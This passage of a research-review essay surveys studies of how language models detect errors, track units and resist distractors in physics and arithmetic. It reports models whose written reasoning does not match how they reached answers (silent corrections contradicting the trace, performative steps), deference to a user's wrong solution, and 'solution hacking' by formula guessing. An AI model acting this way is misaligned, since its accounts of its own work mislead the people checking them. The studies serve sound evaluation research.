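Accuracy also measures two abilities together. A model had to detect the error and then depart from the working it had been told to continue. The sample responses show considerable hesitation over the second step. The genuine response identifies the missing square as a mistake, then raises the concern that the user wants the model to continue from the earlier steps, even though this would lead to an incorrect result. The printed passage ends without a decision. The pseudo-genuine response raises the same concern and points out that the user wants the correct answer.

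A model that detected the error but followed the instruction would get the same mark as one that missed the error. The effect could also differ between errors. If the units are wrong, the given solution can't be right under any reading, so the model has a strong reason to reject it. If h is missing, the model can treat the expression as the user's choice of approximation and accept it. Part of DeepSeek-R1's low score with h dropped could therefore come from deference rather than failure to detect the error. The experiment could have separated the two by also counting how often each model mentioned the error in its trace.

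Chance is a less serious concern. Qiu and colleagues do not state how many attempts each score is based on, but a score of 97% implies at least 29, since 27 correct answers out of 28 would round to 96%. With 29 attempts in each condition, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 97% to 37% would be far too large to be due to chance. Gemini's fall from 97% to 78% would amount to five or six extra failures, which is weaker evidence of a real decline.

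The larger problem is that all the attempts concern the same question, which more attempts would not solve. Five of the six planted errors alter the same denominator. The results may reflect something particular to this question, such as how familiar the inverse-square law is or how well constant gravity works as an approximation. The researchers also report no scores for students given the altered solutions. If students missed the dropped h as often as DeepSeek-R1 did, its failure would be little evidence of a difference between models and people.

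The experiment gives good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 corrected this solution much more often when the units were wrong. It gives weaker evidence that unit checks caused the difference, and very little evidence about how far the pattern extends to other problems or models.

### Newer models and faulty questions

All of these scores come from models from early 2025. Later that year, Qiu and colleagues published a version of the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with the same headline figures of 36.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% for students. In March 2026, the project page still listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model.

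By then the figure was badly out of date. In *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on recent science Olympiads, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, slightly above the best human score. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of research problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them.

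PHYBench itself also contained errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), John Sous of Yale University and six co-authors tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six physics benchmarks, including PHYBench, and had physicists examine the answers marked wrong. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of the 250 answers examined contained a physics error by the model. The rest were marked wrong because of problems with the tests, such as ambiguous questions, incorrect reference answers and faulty grading. Scores on the six benchmarks were as low as 30% before the corrections and as high as 94% afterwards.

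Qiu and colleagues had found the same kind of fault in an earlier benchmark, OlympiadBench, where 14 of 36 sampled physics problems had questionable answers. One of those problems was to use dimensional analysis to find a formula for the power radiated by an accelerating charge. The stored answer left the exponents as unknown letters, so the grader marked correct formulas wrong.

Faulty questions could affect the count of first mistakes, because a model that disagrees with a wrong reference answer may not have made a mistake. The 12-in-250 figure doesn't apply directly to that count, because it comes from stronger models, which make fewer real errors. Faulty questions are less of a concern in the planted-error experiment, because the reference answer to problem 719 is correct and follows in a few lines from the equations given.

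None of the newer results repeats that experiment, and high scores on fresh problems don't show how a model would do in it. DeepSeek-R1 solved problem 719 almost every time when it worked alone, yet it usually failed when given a solution with h missing. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) observes that even the latest models still drift, make inconsistent choices and forget established results during a research project. A model working on such a project spends much of its time continuing from earlier work, some of which will be wrong.

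## Do the checks a model writes down do the correcting?

When a model writes that an expression has the wrong units and then replaces it, the unit check may have caused the correction, since a model's next words depend on everything it has written so far. But the model may also have corrected the error internally, in the calculations behind each word, and written the check afterwards. Or the check may have had no effect on the answer. In the trace from the Mars experiment, DeepSeek-R1 had already questioned the formula before it mentioned units, which is one reason to doubt that the check caught the error. All three possibilities can produce the same text, so reading more traces won't show which one is right. Researchers have to change the trace, or the model's internal state, and see whether the answer changes.

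### Right answers after wrong traces

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, did this with simple arithmetic. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution to each of a large set of maths questions, with one wrong calculation in each opening. The researchers put this opening at the start of a model's trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They marked the conclusion of the trace and the final answer separately. They tested Qwen3-4B and three R1-distilled models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

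In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The largest R1-distilled model continued from there, calculated that 10 eggs were left and concluded that she earns $20. After the trace ended, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs were left and that she earns $18. It did not mention that this contradicted the trace.

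On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the R1-distilled models gave a right answer after a wrong trace (a silent correction) in roughly 55–78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in under 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected 42.7% of errors openly and 20.1% silently. On MATH500, a harder set, it corrected 81.9% openly. The number of corrections in a trace is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a model recovers from, at least when comparing models.

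Models do not seem to need training in long reasoning to correct errors silently. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reported that every model it tested, including those without such training, could recover from planted errors, and that some did so implicitly.

Phan and colleagues also varied the set-up. The table gives the share of GSM8K cases in which the trace ended wrong and the answer was right:

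| Condition | R1-distilled 8B | R1-distilled 14B | R1-distilled 32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, model continues | 55% | 77% | 74% | 20% |
| Same, on newly written problems | 69% | 71% | 72% | 49% |
| Question hidden from the model | 41% | 62% | 67% | 12% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 32% | 55% | 63% | 12% |
| Trace ends straight after the error | 67% | 78% | 80% | 81% |
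| "Wait" added to prompt a second look | 22% | 31% | 30% | 3% |

The newly written problems test whether the models had memorised the answers. GPT-5 changed the names and numbers in each question, and the models recovered about as often as on the original questions, or more often, so memorisation does not explain the recoveries.

The last row shows that written checks do some of the correcting. According to Phan and colleagues, silent recovery fell because the added "Wait" led models to fix the error in the trace instead. Adding "Wait" also raised overall accuracy for all four models, but it did not always work. In the duck problem, the model wrote that something did not seem right and that it would double-check. It then redid the calculation from 6 eggs used and confirmed $20, but its final answer was still $18. Like the failed check on the constant Martian temperature, this one started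 from the faulty value.

### Detecting an error or redoing the sum

Phan and colleagues interpret the silent corrections as a "hidden critique ability", meaning that the model detects the error internally. The model might instead solve the problem again when it writes the answer, without using the trace. They tested this by hiding the question and by forcing the answer to refer back to the trace. The model still recovered, but less often.

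These controls don't fully rule out the alternative. With the question hidden, the trace in the duck problem still contained the 16 eggs, the 3, the 4 and the price, everything needed to solve it. The model also wrote out the correct sum in its answer, so it could have added 3 and 4 again and got 7 without detecting that the 6 was wrong. This explanation also fits the GSM8K results, where recovery was most common when the trace ended straight after the error, leaving no further wrong working to copy.

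Silent recovery almost disappeared when the models made their own mistakes. The smallest R1-distilled model gave a right answer after a wrong trace on 1.9% of ordinary GSM8K questions, and in every other case the figure was below 1%. These figures are low partly because they are shares of all questions, and most traces were correct. The smallest model recovered from about 11% of its wrong traces on GSM8K, still far below 55%.

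This is probably because the planted errors were in sums the models could easily do. A model's own mistakes tend to occur in the parts of a problem it finds difficult, and trying again does not make those parts easier. A model that misunderstands how a string moves in a mechanics problem will probably misunderstand it again when it writes the answer.

### Steering the model towards criticism

To look for the mechanism, Phan and colleagues compared the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers. They used 1,000 GSM8K training questions to build pairs of runs, one with a planted error and a silent correction, and one with no error. The average difference between the two is what they call the critique vector:

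v = average of (state in the corrected run − state in the ordinary run)

They then added a multiple of v to the state at one layer while the model worked on other tasks:

new state = old state + αv

The vector influences whether models find errors. On ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong paragraph in a solution, α = 1 improved detection of faulty solutions by about 5%, and negative values made it worse. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to slightly above 50% with α = −1. As a control, the researchers added the model's representation of the word "wrong" instead, which had no consistent effect.

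It is less clear what the vector represents. The researchers recorded the states while the models were writing their final answers, which contradicted the trace in the corrected runs and agreed with it in the ordinary ones. The vector could therefore represent disagreement with earlier text, whatever the reason for it. The words most closely associated with it ("Wait", "however" and "but" in one model, "wrongly" and "Nope" in another) fit either reading. Steering also sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions. But it raised the models' overall accuracy on ProcessBench by about 2 points, which it would not have done if it had only made them object more.

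In a second study, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could detect a model's errors from its internal state but had little success fixing them. They trained a simple classifier on that state to predict whether a solution was wrong. Given one wrong and one right solution, the classifier ranked them correctly about 95% of the time for a small Qwen model and 85% for an R1-distilled one. They then tried to improve the answers of two small Qwen models by steering, choosing among several attempts, asking for a revision and copying in states from correct solutions, but none of these methods helped much.

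The two results are compatible. Yuan and colleagues studied mistakes the models had made themselves, and a model that detects such a mistake may still not know the right step. Planted arithmetic errors are unusually easy to correct because the model can already do the sum.

### Which written checks change the answer

Checks that a model writes after reaching an answer rarely change it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and located every candidate answer in them. Over 90% of the passages after the first candidate confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

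This count leaves out checks made during the derivation, which is where a physicist would most often compare units. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the steps in 1,260 solutions to maths, science and argumentation problems, and the links between those steps. Reasoning models made about 19 checks per trace partway through, compared with 6 checks of a finished answer. When a check led to an explicit correction, the original step was valid 64% of the time and its replacement 84% of the time. The replacements contributed to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the original steps.

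This is the best evidence here that written checks improve ordinary solutions, and it includes some physics questions. However, the links between steps are based on how the text reads. Lee and colleagues blocked one model's access to individual earlier steps and measured the effect on later ones. The links matched these effects little better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours did. A replacement step may therefore follow a check in the text without depending on it.

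Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured dependence more directly. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is the average size of the two effects.

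The second condition is particularly useful for judging checks. When a check finds nothing wrong, the answer usually stays the same, even if the check would have caught an error. Altering the earlier steps introduces errors, so a working check should move the model back towards its original answer.

Many steps had almost no effect in either condition. On a standard set of maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large model, moved the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was nearly 60%. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In some cases a model wrote a correct check and then followed the earlier, wrong steps. Steering the model's internal state made it follow the check in at most about 51% of such cases.

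Some of this text comes after the model has settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked how strongly nine models' internal states favoured the correct answer at each step. In 58% of the mismatches they found between the internal state and the trace, this signal had stopped changing while the model kept writing. They defined this category by the lack of change, so the signal alone can't prove that the text was useless. But when they replaced the text in these steps, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

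### How models validate a sum internally

A correction made internally does not have to come from understanding. In *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), four small models judged short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models usually noticed an error when it was in only the equation or only the final sentence, so that the two numbers disagreed, but usually missed it when both numbers were 16. The weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, got only about 12% of the cases with matching errors right, although it computed 5 + 8 correctly every time.

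Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to what they call consistency heads. These are attention heads, components that relate one part of a text to another, and they respond to whether the digits in the two places match. They sit in the lower and middle layers, but the correct sum becomes available only in higher layers, so the model compares the written numbers before it has worked out the correct one. When the researchers copied information from layer 22 back into layer 1, accuracy on the consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

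This is an internal check on form. It misses errors carried consistently through a solution, like those in the altered Mars solutions that Qiu and colleagues wrote.

Much larger models can show a similar weakness when they grade solutions. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed one number in the middle of 720 correct solutions and left the final answers alone. DeepSeek's V4-Flash accepted 93% of the solutions both before and after the change. It rejected far more when the final answer was wrong, but fewer of these if the same wrong number also appeared throughout the working. This leniency towards consistent wrong answers is stronger evidence of the weakness, because a grader might reasonably dismiss one stray number as a typing error.

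### From arithmetic to physics

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and silent recovery may be rarer in physics. A model can redo 3 + 4 while writing its answer, but to recover from a wrong gravity term in the Mars problem, it would have to correct the term and repeat the integration that follows. Even within mathematics, the R1-distilled models recovered less often on the harder MATH500 problems, in 41–59% of cases.

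But a familiar law may be almost as easy to restate as a sum. A model that has learned the inverse-square law could write GM/(R_m + h)² in its next line without comment, just as 7 replaced 6 in the answer to the duck problem. The Mars experiment scored only final answers, so a silent correction would count as a success. Some of DeepSeek-R1's recoveries from errors with wrong units may therefore have involved no written unit check. A unit check could also appear in the trace but play no part in the recovery.

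Zhao and colleagues' method would need some adaptation to test unit checks, because it changes numbers and a unit check consists mostly of symbols. The equivalent would be to change m²/s² to m/s² in the written check and see whether the model still rejects the formula.

Little is known about how models handle units internally. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models did well when the two lengths were far apart and much worse when they were close. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences. The lengths converted to a common scale explained under 4%. The model seemed to weigh the number and the unit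 as separate clues instead of converting both lengths to the same unit.

This would be a poor way to compare lengths, but we can learn little from it about unit checks, because Sasaki and colleagues did not test whether models can follow dimensions through an equation.

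## What happens when units cannot separate the relevant quantity from an irrelevant one?

Units can expose wrong formulas and also help a solver decide which numbers in a question belong in the formula. If a question about an object's kinetic energy also mentions the floor area of the laboratory, units alone rule the area out, just as they rule out the mass in a formula for a pendulum's period. But if the question mentions the energy of a second object, units cannot rule it out, and the solver has to understand that the second object has nothing to do with the first.

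Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared how much the two kinds of detail distract language models. Their benchmark, DECOY, contains 155 families of physics problems. The four prompts in each family differ only in one detail that does not affect the correct answer.

### Measuring distraction

In one family, an object with a mass of 2.0 kg moves at 6.0 m/s, and the laboratory floor has an area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². In all four prompts, the kinetic energy is

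E = ½mv² = ½ × 2.0 × 6.0² = 36.0 J

To certify that the extra detail does not change the answer, a computer algebra program solves the governing law for that answer, substitutes any stated assumptions and lists the remaining symbols. Here only m and v remain, so the floor area cannot affect the result. The program also recalculates the number. The certificate does not prove that a physicist would immediately see that the detail is irrelevant, and Mishra and colleagues have not yet tested this on human readers.

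They then gave a model each prompt followed by the correct answer, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to that answer. A family's score is the largest fall in this probability relative to the first prompt:

S = largest of [log p(correct answer | first prompt) − log p(correct answer | another prompt)]

S uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats. Mishra and colleagues call a model sensitive on a family if S is at least 0.5 nats, which means the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. A solver that used only the relevant quantities would have an S of zero.

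The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 7 billion parameters. It correctly answered 36.0 J on all four prompts about the floor area. But the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest floor and the largest, which reduced its probability to a little over a third of what it was for the smallest floor. The family therefore counts as sensitive even though every answer was correct.

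The size of the fall matters, because a score slightly above zero means little. If the irrelevant number shifted the model's confidence at random, the first prompt would have the lowest probability of the four only a quarter of the time, so S would be positive in three out of four families.

### Same units and different units

The results for Qwen2.5-7B depended on the kind of detail that changed:

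| What changes between prompts | Families scored | Sensitive | Mean S (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant variable, such as floor area | 35 | 12 (34.3%) | 0.52 |
| An irrelevant quantity in the same units as the answer | 100 | 53 (53.0%) | 1.33 |
| The units in which the question states the relevant quantity | 5 | 5 (100%) | 9.02 |

The first two rows differ in the direction one would expect if units help a model ignore irrelevant numbers, but the evidence is fairly weak. If the two rates were really equal, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because that calculation treats the families as independent and 110 of the 155 closely resemble at least one other.

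The grouping also doesn't quite match what a unit check can rule out. A second object's mass has different units from an energy, but a formula could still contain the ratio of the two masses, so a unit check would not exclude the second mass.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote no working before Mishra and colleagues recorded the probabilities, so written unit checks can't explain the gap. If units helped the model here, they did so in its internal calculations.

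The third row measures something else. In one of these families, a meter reads 200 W, 0.2 kW, 200 J/s or 200,000 mW, and the model must give the power in watts. The log-probability of the correct answer fell most, by 13.55 nats, when the prompt gave 0.2 kW. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the value in watts and the value displayed in the prompt. This is a failure to convert a relevant quantity rather than to ignore an irrelevant one. Five families is a very small sample, although the model was also sensitive on eight of ten similar families that the researchers added later.

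### When the numbers nearly match

The most extreme same-unit example concerns torque, the turning effect of a force. A force of 20.0 N acts at 60° on a lever arm of 0.4 m, so the torque is 0.4 × 20.0 × sin 60° = 6.928 N·m. The prompt also mentions a separate wrench in an adjacent workshop, whose torque is set to 3.5, 6.9, 10.0 or 14.0 N·m. When the wrench's torque changed from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 10.03 nats, which means the probability fell by a factor of about 23,000.

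Qwen2.5-7B was never likely to give the correct answer, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The probability of that answer was already about 10⁻²⁰ on the first prompt, perhaps partly because the stored answer has "N*m" where the model writes "N.m". The model wrote 13.86, 6.84, 8.0 and 8.0 N·m. The closest to the correct answer, 6.84, came from the prompt with the near-match, where the probability of the exact answer was lowest.

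The second model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 8 N·m on all four prompts. That is 0.4 × 20.0 without the sine, so the units are still right. Because both models fail at the basic calculation, this family provides little evidence about whether a distractor can mislead a model that can do it.

A different family of problems suggests that a matching number matters more than a matching unit. An object of mass 2.0 kg moves at 3.0 m/s around a circle of radius 1.0 m, which requires a force of mv²/r = 18 N. The irrelevant detail is a wall's temperature, set to 9, 18, 27 or 45 °C. Nothing else in the problem is measured in degrees, so units rule the temperature out. Yet the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 2.30 nats, but only when the temperature was 18 °C.

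Qwen2.5-7B answered 6.0 N every time. The formula mv/r gives this value, so the model may not have squared the speed. If so, a unit check would have exposed the error, because mv/r does not have units of force. The model gave its answer without any working in which to make such a check.

However, the distractor's numerical closeness to the answer does not explain the results as a whole. Across 100 families, its correlation with the size of the fall was only 0.074, although some near-matches did produce large falls, such as 1.6 Hz beside an answer of 1.592 Hz. Separating the effect of units from the effect of numbers would require two versions of the same problem in which the distractor has the same number but a different unit, such as a wall at 18 °C in one and an unrelated force of 18 N in the other.

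Mishra and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling four attention heads in one layer cancelled the fall on 20 strongly sensitive same-unit families, and on average reversed it. One head accounted for nearly all of the effect. The same intervention worked on five families whose distractors had different units, which suggests a shared mechanism, but it had no reliable effect in the other two models.

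### Other models and wrong answers

Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive on 22.9% of the families, compared with 50.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two models are about the same size, so small size alone does not explain this kind of distraction. Of the 32 families that affected Llama, 25 also affected Qwen.

The third model, a 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, was sensitive on 27.1% of families and stable on 36 of the 53 same-unit families that had distracted Qwen2.5-7B. Training in long reasoning seems to have helped, particularly by teaching the model to reject irrelevant quantities that units cannot exclude.

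The other figures make that reading doubtful. The R1-distilled model was stable on 42 of Qwen's 70 sensitive families. These include 36 of the 53 with a same-unit distraction and none of the five with restated units, so the remaining six must come from the 12 with an irrelevant variable. The model therefore avoided 68% of the same-unit distractions and 50% of the irrelevant variables, a difference that could easily be chance with so few families. It is also more than four times as large as Qwen2.5-7B, and Mishra and colleagues scored its answers before it could write a trace. They leave open whether reasoning contributed to the result.

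*DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) provides the missing evidence on traces and on actual wrong answers. The study added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics word problems in Bangla. Some sentences gave a number for the same kind of object as the one in the question, such as a neighbour's apples in a problem about one child's apples. Others gave a different property of the original objects, such as their weight when the question is how many there are. Error rates were 46–94% with the first kind of sentence and 24–81% with the second, depending on the group of models.

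This agrees with the first two rows of the DECOY table, but it has a similar weakness. A neighbour's apples have the same unit as the child's apples, but they also fit the story in the same way. Al Nazi and colleagues did not control how close the irrelevant numbers were to the answer, either.

Long traces helped only partly. Two small reasoning models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, did better than the ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters. But the irrelevant sentences still lowered their accuracy by 14–20 points, even though the models wrote nearly twice as much working.

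Marking irrelevant quantities also helped. Al Nazi and colleagues trained models to write each problem as a diagram of linked calculations and label every quantity the answer does not need. Adding the labels to this training raised a 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems with distractors from 60.4% to 65.4%, but made almost no difference on the original problems. Deciding which quantities belong in a calculation seems partly separate from the ability to carry it out.

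### Can models keep track of units?

A unit check can only be as reliable as the model's record of the units. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested this in *Fragile Thoughts* by altering partial solutions to grade-school word problems and having 13 models finish them. They planted an arithmetic error in one set of 100 problems, and in another they restated an intermediate result in a different unit.

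The second change is not really an error. In one problem, David takes 10 minutes to wash 4 windows, and the task is to find how many minutes he needs for 64. The correct intermediate result is 160 minutes, which the altered solution gives as the equivalent 9,600 seconds. A dimensional check correctly finds nothing wrong. The model only has to detect that the question requires an answer in minutes.

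The table shows how much each change affected accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the models:

| Model | Arithmetic error | Result in another unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 |
| Mistral Large | −8 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 |

Changing the unit sharply lowered scores only for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini. The large models lost between 1 and 8 points, and with 100 problems, none of those losses was statistically significant. Small models handled changed units better than bad arithmetic, but greater size helped less with changed units. These losses may be overstated because some questions do not name a unit. If the question is only "How long will it take?", a correct answer in seconds is marked wrong, which is why Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal urge caution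 about this result.

Two responses show that the mark is a poor measure of unit tracking. GPT-4o-mini correctly worked out that David needs 160 minutes, but then converted this to seconds and answered 9,600, which was in the wrong unit. On another problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered and reached the right answer by rejecting 10,800 seconds as an incorrect value for three hours, even though three hours is 10,800 seconds.

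Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, removed the ambiguity by always naming the unit for the answer. He compared 1,000 problems with versions restated in smaller units, such as centimetres for metres. Four of the five systems tested still gave the right answer 97–99.9% of the time. They included two versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and one version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so even small models can convert simple units dependably. These models could write out some working, unlike Qwen2.5-7B in the DECOY test, which may explain why restating the units had so little effect on their accuracy.

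Scoring errors could have hidden this kind of competence. In a separate part of the study, Atta-Duncan gave the models numbers in scientific notation, and his first scoring program did not recognise answers such as 1.494 × 10⁴ litres. It marked only 1.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers correct, compared with 98.8% once he allowed for the notation.

The fifth system, Mistral Small 4, did make unit errors. Its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, and 265 of its 301 wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. Its typical response was only 11 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with well over a hundred for the Qwen models, so it may have skipped the conversion because it wrote out so little working.

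In one example, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model must give their total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, then gave 3,630 metres as its final answer. Centimetres and metres both measure length, so a dimensional check would miss the error. Catching it would require comparing the units themselves, or checking whether 11 boards of that size could total more than three and a half kilometres.

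## When does checking an answer replace deriving it?

In most of the examples so far, a solver already had an answer and used units or limiting cases to test it. A solver who knows roughly what the formula should look like can also guess one and adjust it until it passes these checks, without deriving it. The formula may be correct, but the working does not show why. The checks also no longer count as independent evidence, because the solver used them to choose the formula.

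### A pendulum formula from one measurement

Units require a pendulum's period to be √(l/g) multiplied by some function of the angle of swing. Suppose a solver overlooks the angle, writes t = C√(l/g), and finds C by timing one pendulum. A pendulum 1 metre long that swings out to 5° from the vertical takes 2.007 seconds. With g = 9.81 m/s², √(l/g) is 0.3193 seconds, so

C = 2.007/0.3193 = 6.286

This is within 0.1% of 2π, and a solver who recognises the number will probably write 2π instead. The formula then passes every test with small swings. A 4-metre pendulum takes twice as long as a 1-metre one, and a heavier weight makes no difference. But units had already settled both of those results. To test the part that the solver left out, someone has to change the angle:

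| Swing from vertical | Fitted formula | True period | True period longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.007 s | 2.007 s | 0% |
| 30° | 2.007 s | 2.041 s | 1.7% |
| 60° | 2.007 s | 2.153 s | 7.3% |
| 90° | 2.007 s | 2.368 s | 18% |
| 150° | 2.007 s | 3.535 s | 76% |

A derivation of a pendulum's period starts from the force. At an angle θ, the part of gravity that pulls the weight back along its arc is mg sin θ, so the angular acceleration is −(g/l) sin θ. For small angles in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the acceleration is about −(g/l)θ. The solution is θ₀ cos(√(g/l) t), where θ₀ is the largest angle. A cosine repeats every 2π, so the period is 2π√(l/g).

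This is the same formula, but now the solver knows where 2π comes from and when the formula applies. At 90°, sin θ is 1 while θ is 1.57, so the pull is 36% weaker than the approximation assumes and the swing takes longer. Without the approximation, the period is

t = 2π√(l/g) (1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

The shortcut left out how the pull depends on the angle, which a limiting-case test could have revealed. If the weight is on a rigid rod and starts exactly upright, at 180°, it balances there and never swings, so the period should go to infinity. The fitted formula still gives 2 seconds. But a solver who has forgotten the angle is unlikely to think of that test.

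In a multiple-choice exam, the options can supply a numerical constant that a student would otherwise have to measure or derive. If the options for a pendulum's period were 2π√(l/g), 2π√(g/l), 2πl/g and 2πgl, a student could find the right one from units alone. Davis (2018), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed a 75-question practice paper for the SAT physics test, which some American students took when applying to university until it was discontinued in 2021. Of the five questions that called for symbolic algebra, three could be answered by dimensional analysis and elimination, and a fourth by qualitative reasoning and elimination.

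Davis worried about programs that would be good at tests but bad at physics. A school science test he examined gave noon temperatures of 42, 45, 48 and 51 on four successive Wednesdays in March and asked for the next. The expected answer was 54. Davis pointed out that it is easy to write a program that continues the sequence, but much harder to write one that can detect that weather doesn't work like this.

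### Right answers by the wrong method

Removing the options makes guessing harder but does not prevent it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term solution hacking for a correct answer in which a shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem was meant to test. They apply three criteria:

- The shortcut replaces a step the problem is meant to test, rather than an incidental one.
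- It bypasses the ability being tested. An unusual but valid method does not count.
- The working does not establish the answer independently, but only shows that it fits some of the conditions.

These criteria concern how a technique is used, so dimensional analysis can either derive an answer or replace the derivation. If a question asks what happens to a pendulum's period when its length quadruples and its swing angle stays the same, a solver who has listed the right quantities can derive from units alone that the period doubles, without knowing how the period depends on the angle. If the question asks for a derivation of the small-swing period, units leave a constant C undetermined, and fitting C to a measurement skips the main step, which is deriving it.

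Ren and colleagues call this kind of shortcut formula guessing. The solver guesses a formula's form from memory, plausibility or dimensions, then fits or checks the constants. In their main analysis, formula guessing accounted for 66% of the 139 physics solutions that their detector flagged. The category also includes formulas that a model remembered, so the share that relied on units could be lower. The classification is also rough, since an early version of the detector and a human expert agreed on the type of shortcut in only 48% of the solutions that both flagged.

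One of their physics examples asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. An ordinary chain hangs in a curve called a catenary. The model got stuck on the tension, then recalled that this kind of rope forms a parabola instead, added a two-line justification and received full credit.

The derivation it skipped is short. Each point on the rope has a fraction u of the rope's mass on one side of it. Because the natural length is zero, the tension at that point is proportional to how far the rope is stretched there, so its horizontal and vertical parts are k dx/du and k dy/du for some constant k. Nothing pulls the rope sideways between its ends, so the horizontal part is constant and x is linear in u. The vertical part supports the weight, so it changes linearly with u, which makes y quadratic in u. Since x is linear in u, y is also quadratic in x, and the rope hangs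 in a parabola.

Unit checks and limiting-case tests would have done little to distinguish the catenary from the parabola. The equations for both curves have the right units, and a catenary that sags only slightly is almost exactly a parabola.

### How often models take shortcuts

To find out how often this happens, Ren and colleagues first had experts label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One expert with a PhD in the subject judged each solution without seeing the detector's result. The experts found shortcuts in 26.5% of the physics solutions. The researchers deliberately included many solutions that an early detector had flagged, so this figure is not an estimate of the usual rate.

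They corrected for this by treating flagged and unflagged solutions separately:

estimated rate = (share flagged × share of those that experts confirmed) + (share not flagged × share of those that experts called shortcuts)

The early detector flagged about 13% of these models' physics solutions overall. Experts confirmed 53.6% of the flagged solutions they saw and found shortcuts in 16.7% of the others, which gives

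0.13 × 0.536 + 0.87 × 0.167 ≈ 0.22

About two-thirds of this estimate comes from the second term, which depends on roughly a dozen solutions, so 22% is only approximate.

The final detector is a majority vote by three language models, in which no model judges its own work. In physics, its recall was 0.58, meaning that it found 58% of the shortcuts the experts had identified. Ren and colleagues applied it to 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts:

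| Model | Physics solutions flagged | Accuracy, all subjects | Correct answers flagged, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 6% | 45.6% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7% | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8% | 37.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11% | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12% | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 19.6% | 19.0% |
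| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 15.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 10.1% | 44.1% |

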